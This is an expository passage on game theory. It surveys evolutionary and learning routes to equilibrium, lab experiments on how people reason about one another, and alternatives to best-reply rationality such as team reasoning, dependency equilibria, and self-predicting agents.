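Players can also reach equilibrium without predicting anything. In the most common model of evolution in games, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and declines if it earns less. The Darwin rule applies the same idea to one person's deliberation, with probabilities in place of population shares.

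Evolution can rule out some equilibria. In the earlier game where two partners gain only if both sign a contract, both refusing is an equilibrium. But if a few people in a population of refusers start to sign, they do better than the refusers whenever they meet each other, and signing spreads. In a population playing Chicken, a driver who doesn't swerve gets 7 while the others get 6 if everyone else swerves, and a driver who swerves gets 2 while the others get 0 if nobody else does. The population therefore settles with two-thirds of drivers swerving, which matches the game's mixed equilibrium.

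Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no small group using another strategy can spread. Every such strategy is a best reply to itself, so a population that uses it is in equilibrium. But some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, and Skyrms found that populations can behave chaotically even in fairly simple games. At Harper's request, he tried his counting rule on one of these games, and it led directly to an equilibrium that the evolutionary process had not reached.

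A comment on *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* accepts that none of this shows what highly rational players should do. Rational players might reach equilibrium even if simple creatures fail to, and simple creatures that do reach it may have been led there by a history that two rational strangers don't share. A newcomer to a population that always hunts hare should hunt hare too, but only because the others have been doing so, and would have had just as good a reason to hunt stag if they had been hunting stag.

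Learning has the same limitation, because the theorems describe what happens after many rounds. Harsanyi's claim was about the first round, where play depends on the players' initial beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player with a private strategy to play her part in any equilibrium. If she has noticed that her opponent usually chooses rock in similar games of rock, paper, scissors, they think she might naturally choose paper.

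## How do people reason about one another in experiments?

Strangers who play a game once can't learn from each other's past choices, so they have to rely on what they expect of people in general. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) described a game in which A can either take x dollars or leave the decision to B. B then chooses whether they both get nothing or A gets $1 million and B gets $1. By backward induction, A should rely on B whenever x is below a million. But when Rosenthal asked people how large x would have to be before they took it, they always named less than a million, even if he told them that B was a very sensible person. He concluded that when the stakes are high, people don't treat the rationality of others as completely dependable. He recommended that A treat B's choice as a gamble and estimate the odds.

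Randolph Beard and Richard Beil tested this with real money in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (1994). If A relied on B, B chose between two outcomes. The first paid A $10 and B $5. The second paid A $3 and B either $4.75 or $3, depending on the version. *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011) lists the results. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how likely B must be to choose the first outcome before A should rely on her.

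| A's safe payoff | B's loss if she lets A down | A relied on B | B came through when relied on | Reliability A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.75 | $0.25 | 34% | 83% | 96% |
| $7.00 | $0.25 | 80% | 100% | 57% |
| $9.75 | $2.00 | 53% | 100% | 96% |

In the first version, A risks $6.75 to gain 25 cents. Nearly everyone in B's position maximised her payoff, but not enough did to justify that risk, so the players who refused it were right. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn repeated this version for ten rounds, with changing partners and payoffs in euros, and 18 of the 30 people in B's position chose the option that paid them less at least once. Protest against unequal payoffs doesn't fully explain this, because they were no more reliable when the better option gave both players €10.

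### The same equilibrium, opposite choices

Goeree and Holt (2001) studied pairs of similar games in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. In one game of each pair, people played much as equilibrium theory predicts, and in the other they didn't. The players, usually 50 per game, were economics undergraduates who had practised on a different game. They played each new game once, for money.

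The clearest case is the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu invented in 1994. An airline has lost two identical antiques, and each owner claims between 180 and 300 cents. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, then takes an amount R from whoever claimed more and gives it to whoever claimed less. If one owner claims 300, the other does better by claiming 299, so 300 is never a best reply. Once both owners have ruled out 300, the same reasoning rules out 299, and so on down to 180. For any R above 1, 180 is the only rationalizable claim. Unlike in Stag Hunt, common knowledge of rationality is enough to produce the equilibrium.

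| R | Average claim | What about 80% of players claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 201 | 180, the lowest possible |
| 5 | 280 | 300, the highest possible |

The same 50 people played both versions. If A is sure that B will claim 300, he loses 179 cents by claiming 300 instead of 299 when R is 180, but only 4 cents when R is 5. Generosity alone doesn't explain the results, because two people who wanted the largest combined payoff would claim 300 in both versions. Experience doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the equilibrium either. In a related experiment with claims between 80 and 200 and an R of 5, the equilibrium was 80, but the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over five rounds.

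Goeree and Holt also tested the odd prediction that a player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend only on the other player's payoffs. In their basic version of Matching Pennies, A gets 80 cents if the coins match and 40 if they don't, and B gets the reverse. They then changed only what A gets when both show heads.

| A's payoff if both show heads | A shows heads: equilibrium | A shows heads: observed | B shows heads: equilibrium | B shows heads: observed |
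|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The people in A's position responded strongly to their own payoffs, and those in B's position seem to have expected this. With 320 cents at stake, only four of the 25 people in B's position showed heads, but this was just enough to make heads the better choice for A. If only three had, tails would have paid more.

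In another game, B has four possible actions. Three of them are played in some equilibrium, but each could lose her a dollar or more. The fourth is not played in any equilibrium and always pays 30 cents. About two-thirds of players chose it. It is the best reply for anyone who thinks the probability of one of A's two actions is between about 3% and 90%, so it is sensible for a player who doesn't know which equilibrium to expect.

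### Levels of reasoning

Suppose everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should guess above 67. If nobody does, nobody should guess above 44, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average first guess was 36.73. Level-k models explain such results by assuming that people take only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as guessing at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0, so guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1, so guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15.

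The level-k model ends the regress because the modeller stipulates what level-0 players do, and every other conjecture follows from that choice. The conjectures are also wrong whenever people differ in level, and nobody above level 0 considers that others might think as far ahead as they do.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, higher-level players are less naive because they best-reply to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. Suppose that for every 8 players at level 0 there are 12 at level 1 and 9 at level 2. A level-2 player expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. A level-3 player, who also counts the level-2 players, expects an average of 36 and guesses 24. Guesses therefore fall slowly towards 0 as the level rises, and if few players are above level 3, a level-3 player's beliefs about the group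 are almost correct.

In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected people's reasoning as well as their guesses. They put 72 students into teams of two, and each student suggested a number and wrote a message to persuade their teammate. The average suggestion was 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's result. On a cautious reading of the messages, 13 students were at level 0, 31 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and none higher. Only three identified 0 as the equilibrium. After reading their teammates' messages, the students lowered their average guess to about 31. That put the target at around 21, so a level-2 guess would have been very close, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would have been far off.

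The choice of level-0 rule matters more in another game that Wang and colleagues tested. From left to right, ten boxes contain the numbers 19 down to 11, then 20. Each player picks a box and gets its number, plus a bonus of 20 if that box is immediately to the left of the other player's. If level-0 players pick 20 because it is the largest number, level-1 players pick 11, level-2 players pick 12, and only level-9 players pick 19. Most people picked 19 or 20, but it is unlikely that many of them reasoned nine steps ahead. The messages suggest a simpler explanation. Only 12 of the 31 students at level 0 picked 20, while eight picked 19, and 19 is the best reply to the choices level-0 students actually made. A researcher who inferred levels from choices alone would have misclassified many students.

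### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes but assumes that players correctly predict how often others will make them. If an action gives a player an expected D more than the only alternative, the player chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λD)).

When λ is 0, players choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing a best reply. They make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents, a player chooses the worse action 27% of the time if it costs 20 cents, but only 5% of the time if it costs 60.

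In the version of Matching Pennies with the 320-cent payoff, this λ leads A to show heads with probability 0.82 and B with probability 0.22. Given B's probability, A expects 30 cents more from heads than from tails, for which the formula gives 0.82. Given A's probability, B expects 25 cents less from heads, for which it gives 0.22. Each player's conjecture about the other is therefore correct, as in a Nash equilibrium, although neither always chooses a best reply. Harsanyi's 1973 model of mixed strategies has a similar structure, but he let the private differences between players shrink to zero, whereas here the noise remains.

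The model correctly predicts that A will favour heads, but no value of λ raises A's probability of choosing heads above about 85%, and the observed figure was 96%. The guessing game results are also hard to explain with the model. As a rough approximation, if some guesses were random and the rest were exactly two-thirds of the true average, almost half would have to be random to produce an average of 36.6.

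Rosenthal had used a similar rule in 1981. In his example, a player chooses the better of two actions with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1. If we apply this to the short Centipede game, with payoffs in pounds, A stops at his second move with probability 0.9. B then expects 10 whether she stops or continues, so she is equally likely to do either. A therefore expects 3.95 from continuing at his first move and 0 from stopping, so he continues for certain. Backward induction has him stop at that move, but the 10% chance of a mistake at his second move reverses this result.

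Goeree and Holt suggest a compromise between the two kinds of model. A responds with a little noise to what he thinks B will do, but he assumes more noise in her response to him, still more in what she expects of him, and so on. In their estimates from 37 games, the noise roughly quadruples at each step. Distant steps become so noisy that the starting belief doesn't matter, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a level-0 rule. Players in this model can still be wrong about each other.

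### Thousands of games at once

Researchers had usually tested these models on small sets of games they had chosen themselves. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead generated 2,416 two-by-two games by computer and collected 93,460 decisions from people recruited online. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, without learning the results.

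Each model received a score on a scale from 0%, for predicting that people choose at random, to 100%, for matching a neural network trained on the data.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and misjudgment of others' noise | 86% |
| Level 2, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| Mixed levels, with levels and noise varying by game | 97% |

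In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Nash equilibrium had almost twice the squared error of predicting a 50–50 split in every game. This was partly because Nash equilibrium usually predicts that everyone will make the same choice.

The preprint also compares level-k reasoning with quantal response equilibrium. With noise and risk aversion included, a level-2 model scored 79% and quantal response equilibrium 78%. So even with this much data, people who stop after two steps of reasoning can barely be distinguished from people who predict each other correctly. All the games had at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, which excludes games like Matching Pennies.

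Letting noise depend on the game produced the largest remaining improvement. People chose less consistently when a game needed more steps of reasoning or had more variable payoffs, and more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their choices in the games that this analysis classed as complex.

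### Can the theory guide expectations about real people?

These results don't refute Harsanyi's theory as advice for players who expect each other to be rational. If you know that everyone in the guessing game is rational and expects everyone else to be rational, you should still guess 0. Selten, Harsanyi's co-author, ran many experiments and said that game theory is "for proving theorems, not for playing games".

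Goeree and Holt find this defence unconvincing, because the best way to play depends on what other people actually do. This limits when anyone should follow the theory's conditional advice, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. In Beard and Beil's first version, A would have lost money on average by relying on B, even though five out of six people in B's position made the choice A needed.

The evidence counts more directly against Harsanyi's fallback claim that the theory helps players form reasonable expectations about people who aren't completely rational. In the 320-cent game, the theory predicts that A will show heads half the time, which would make B indifferent between heads and tails. Against the people who actually played, tails earned B an average of 78 cents and heads 42. In the Traveler's Dilemma with an R of 5, a player who expected the other to claim 180, as the theory predicts,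 would also claim 180 and get at most 185. Claiming 299 would usually have paid 304.

Equilibrium can still be a useful place to start, and Goeree and Holt say they begin there when they analyse a new game. It predicted well when R was 180. But to judge beforehand whether to trust it, a player has to consider how much people would lose by making mistakes, and Harsanyi's theory offers little help with that.

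Equilibrium has one advantage over level-k, which is that everyone can know its forecast without making it wrong. A level-k forecast can help one player who knows it, but it may fail once everyone does. For example, if everyone learned that the average guess is usually about 31 and replied with 21, the average would fall to 21 and the forecast would be wrong. Quantal response equilibrium has the same advantage as equilibrium, because its players already predict one another correctly.

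## Must a rational player choose a best reply?

In Hi-Lo, two players who can't communicate each choose Hi or Lo. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. The right choice seems obvious, and Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, reports that people in experiments choose Hi more than 90% of the time. But a player who only looks for a best reply has trouble justifying Hi. It is the best reply if the other player will choose Hi with probability above 1/3, but Lo is better if the probability is lower. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, so common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule it out.

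Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects Hi because it includes payoff dominance as an extra assumption. Some critics instead fault the idea that a rational player forms a belief about the others, treats it as independent of her own choice, and picks the best reply to it. The players in these critics' theories are fully rational in a different sense, and they don't make mistakes or stop after two steps of reasoning.

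### Reasoning as a team

A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, then does her part in it. She therefore chooses Hi in Hi-Lo and hunts stag in Stag Hunt. Robert Sugden pioneered the theory in 1993, and others, including Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Andrew Colman, developed it.

Harsanyi could object, as he did to McClennen, that someone who cares about the group has different payoffs from those in the table. Hi-Lo provides a good answer, because even if each player cares only about the total payoff, which is 4 if both choose Hi and 2 if both choose Lo, both outcomes are still equilibria. Changing what the players want hasn't helped them choose. The objection is harder to answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a team reasoner cooperates although she would get more by defecting whatever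 the other player did.

Bacharach allowed that only some people may reason as a team. Suppose each stag hunter does so with probability 1/2 and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, each hunter's expected payoff is 2.25 before he knows how he will reason. If everyone always hunts hare, each gets 2. The group therefore does better with a policy that team reasoners hunt stag. But once A knows he is a team reasoner, he expects only 2 from Stag and 2.5 from Hare, so following the policy is not his best reply. The policy benefits the group if the probability of team reasoning is above 1/3, but a hunter thinking only of himself would choose Stag only if it were above 2/3.

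It is unclear why a rational person should ask what "we" should do. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology, since people may or may not identify with a group. In Sugden's version, a player has reason to do her part only if she can expect the others to do theirs. Both answers are sensible, but a hunter who meets a stranger still doesn't know whether the stranger is a team reasoner. Team reasoning also doesn't tell the two friends whether to go to the concert or the film, because both are equally good for them as a pair.

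### Imagining a bargain

In 2014, Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed that people ask what they would agree to if they could bargain openly, and then do their part. They called this virtual bargaining and offered it as an account of how real people think. It is close to Harsanyi's idea that bargaining should determine the outcome even when the players can't talk. As in Nash's bargaining solution, the players look for the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

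Radzvilas gives this example:

| | B: Left | B: Centre | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Top** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the players would get nothing without an agreement, the products are 18, 18 and 25, so they choose Bottom and Right. But Radzvilas objects that in a game with several equilibria, any of them could be the outcome if the players fail to agree. Suppose A thinks they would otherwise end up at Top and Left. No agreement could give him more than 6, so he plays Top. If B thinks they would otherwise end up at Middle and Centre, she plays Centre, and both get nothing. The players must therefore choose an equilibrium before they can choose the starting point for their imaginary bargain.

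In Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo, this doesn't matter, because one equilibrium is better for both players than any other. For harder cases, Radzvilas proposes a model that needs no starting point and uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes. If the players in the example settle on 5 each, each gives up one outcome they prefer. Under either of the other agreements, one player gives up two preferred outcomes and the other gives up none.

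Virtual bargainers depart less from orthodox theory than team reasoners do. When no one can enforce an agreement, they consider only agreements that no player would gain by breaking, so they still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Radzvilas's thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), concludes that virtual bargaining and team reasoning both explain how certain people identify mutually advantageous outcomes, but neither fully explains how people coordinate.

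### If we think alike

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that two ideally rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, so they can ignore every outcome in which they act differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the remaining outcomes give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

The orthodox reply is that A's choice has no effect on B's, so he gets 1 more by defecting whatever she does. If Hofstadter's argument has convinced A that B will cooperate, he should defect and get 3.

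Philosophers have a similar disagreement about Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone, or the closed box and another that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects. The choice can't change what is in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the person performs them. It recommends taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

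Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A thinks B will cooperate with probability r if A cooperates and s if A defects. An evidential reasoner in A's position expects 2r from cooperating and 1 + 2s from defecting, so he cooperates if r exceeds s by more than 1/2. A causal reasoner uses the same probability q in both cases, because his act doesn't influence B's. He defects, since 1 + 2q is always more than 2q. The definition of Nash equilibrium also holds the other players' actions fixed, so it fits causal decision theory.

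### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, tries to justify cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He had thought of the idea 24 years earlier, soon after his criticism of Harsanyi, but had put it aside. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, in which the players' actions may be correlated. For each player i, every action a that has positive probability must satisfy

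E[uᵢ | i plays a] ≥ E[uᵢ | i plays b]

for every alternative b. In other words, each action must be best once the player takes into account what it indicates about the others. The following probabilities form such an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B: Cooperate | B: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Cooperate** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **A: Defect** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If A cooperates, there is a 3/4 chance that B does too, and his expected payoff is 1.5. If he defects, there is a 1/4 chance that she cooperates, and his expected payoff is again 1.5. This isn't a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense, because under Aumann's definition a player told to cooperate would still give B a 3/4 chance of cooperating if he defected instead. He would therefore expect 2.5 from defecting.

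Spohn (2003) points out in *Dependency Equilibria and the Casual Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that mutual cooperation is the best dependency equilibrium of this game for both players. But if both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that B would cooperate given that A defects is undefined. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) calls this a technical flaw in Spohn's definition. The usual remedy, which *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) describes, is to start from beliefs that give every action some probability and let the probabilities of the unlikely actions shrink to zero. If all the remaining probability is on both players defecting, A expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, however small that probability is. But if A believes that B would almost certainly cooperate when A defects, A expects almost 3 from defecting.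 Two players who always cooperate would never observe any evidence of which belief was right.

Dependency equilibria are also very common. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends a theorem of Spohn's and proves that any outcome better for all players than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So someone who wanted a single answer for every game, as Harsanyi did, would have even more equilibria to choose between.

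Spohn's answer to the causal objection is unusual because he accepts causal decision theory. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) he argued that causal decision theorists should take only one. He uses models that include how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause the action. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, keep the assumption that neither player's choice causes the other's, but allow the players' beliefs to be "entangled". This is plausible for two people whose decisions have developed together, but strangers who meet once have much less reason to think their decisions are connected.

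### Perfect prediction

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrationality to games in which the players' positions differ. He assumes that the players always predict one another correctly, and that they would have done so even if one of them had chosen differently. He also assumes that they would still have been rational. His method eliminates outcomes instead of strategies:

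1. Find each player's maximin payoff, considering only pure strategies and the outcomes that remain.
2. Eliminate every outcome that gives some player less than this.
3. Repeat until nothing more can be eliminated.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. This eliminates both outcomes in which only one player defects, since the cooperator gets 0. In the next round of elimination, cooperating leads only to 2 and defecting only to 1, so each player's maximin payoff is now 2. This eliminates mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation. In Stag Hunt, the same steps leave only the outcome in which both players hunt stag.

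Fourny calls the remaining outcome the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. He proves that if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, a game has at most one such equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for every player. Some games have none. In Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The first round eliminates only the crash. Driving on then seems to guarantee 7, and since no outcome gives both drivers 7, the second round eliminates everything. Still, in a sample of more than 200 million random three-by-three games, Fourny found that his equilibrium existed more often than a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

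The most questionable step eliminates mutual defection by assuming that if A had cooperated, B would have predicted this and cooperated too. A's choice doesn't cause B's prediction, and Ismail's contradiction about the concert and the film had the same weakness. Fourny replies that this doesn't imply that B's prediction would have stayed the same. A's choice can be free in the sense that he could have acted otherwise, even if B would then have predicted something else. Fourny distinguishes this reasoning from evidential decision theory because it concerns what would have happened, not what A's act indicates. The position is consistent, but A needs a reason to believe that B is such a perfect predictor.

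### Frahm's argument against best replies

Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, argues that rational players need not give best replies to each other. Like Kadane and Larkey, he treats the other players as part of the uncertain world that a decision-maker faces. He assumes that a game has a set of possible solutions, and that in this set each player's strategy logically implies the strategies of the others. So if A changes his strategy, B's must be different too. Frahm concludes that A can't ask what he would gain by changing his strategy while B's stays fixed, because that combination is impossible.

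On this view, a rational player chooses the possible solution that is best for them. All the players do this, so the rational solution must be best for everyone at once. Frahm proves that all such solutions give the players the same payoffs.

We can apply this to the two friends, who get 3 and 1 when they meet and nothing otherwise. Suppose each must go to their own favourite event with the same probability x. Each then expects 4x(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1/2. So both should toss a coin, and each expects 1 instead of the 3/4 they would get under Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Yet if B tosses a coin, A could expect 1.5 by always going to his favourite, so the coin toss isn't a best reply.

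Frahm answers the objection that defecting dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A traveller may prefer Hawaii to home when both are sunny and when both are rainy. It doesn't follow that the traveller should fly to Hawaii if it is raining there and sunny at home. Similarly, defecting is certain to be better for player A only if player B will do the same thing whether A cooperates or defects.

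This is correct, but Frahm doesn't explain where the set of possible solutions comes from. If it contains mutual cooperation and mutual defection, rational players will cooperate. If it contains only mutual defection, they will defect. Frahm dismisses sets with a single member in this game because they could justify any outcome, but that doesn't show that rational players must have a larger set. His argument also requires each player to be certain how the other's strategy corresponds to their own. He accepts that players who lack this certainty can choose independently, and the argument for defecting then applies again. Strangers will usually lack it. His book *Rational Choice and Strategic Conflict* (Frahm 2026) tries more broadly to reconcile game theory with subjective decision theory.

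### Agents that predict themselves

The assumption that players think alike is easiest to defend when they are copies of the same computer program. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe idealised artificial agents that predict their own actions as well as others'. Each agent uses a form of evidential decision theory, treating its own action as evidence about what kind of world it is in, and so about what the other agents are like.

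In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each thinks there is a 20% chance of it, and that otherwise the other's strategy is drawn independently from the same pool as its own. With the payoffs used here, an agent should cooperate once it thinks the chance of a copy is above 1/2, so both defect at first. Each round of mutual defection makes a copy more likely, because copies always act alike and independent strategies often don't. Once only 20% of the pool would have defected in every round so far, the chance of a copy reaches 56%, and both agents start to cooperate and continue for ever. If at least 25% of the pool would always defect against a defector, they would never start cooperating.

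Meulemans and colleagues propose a new family of solution concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best given what its own actions indicate about the others, and its predictions match what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on how to judge the consequences of actions that nobody takes. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium, but some embedded equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, are not Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play in a repeated game approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium.

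The result depends heavily on the probability that the agents initially assign to being copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high probability, because a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They show that an agent could also learn to cooperate by believing, wrongly, that its cooperation causes the other's. Experience of playing together would never contradict this belief, because the two agents always act alike.

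### Where the critics disagree

The approaches give different answers in three of the games.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Concert or film |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reasoning** | Cooperate | Swerve | No answer |
| **Virtual bargaining** | Defect | Depends on the starting point | Depends on the starting point |
| **Dependency equilibrium** | Several, including mutual cooperation | Several, including both swerving | Several, including either event |
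| **Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium** | Cooperate | None exists | Doesn't apply, because of ties |
| **Frahm, with linked strategies** | Cooperate | Swerve | Toss a coin |

All these critics think a player can learn something by considering the players' choices together that she would miss by taking the other's choice as given. Each of their arguments also requires the players to share something, whether a sense of being a team, an idea of how they would bargain, or a similar way of thinking. If A hunts stag for one of these reasons and B doesn't share it, A may get nothing.

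They disagree most about what connects the players' choices. Team reasoners don't have to treat A's choice as evidence about B's, because they are choosing a plan for both. Evidential reasoners choose only for themselves, and would defect if they thought the two choices were unrelated. Fourny and Frahm require a stricter connection, in which B's prediction or strategy would have to be different if A chose differently. Virtual bargainers need no such connection, because they accept only agreements that each player would want to keep if the other did.
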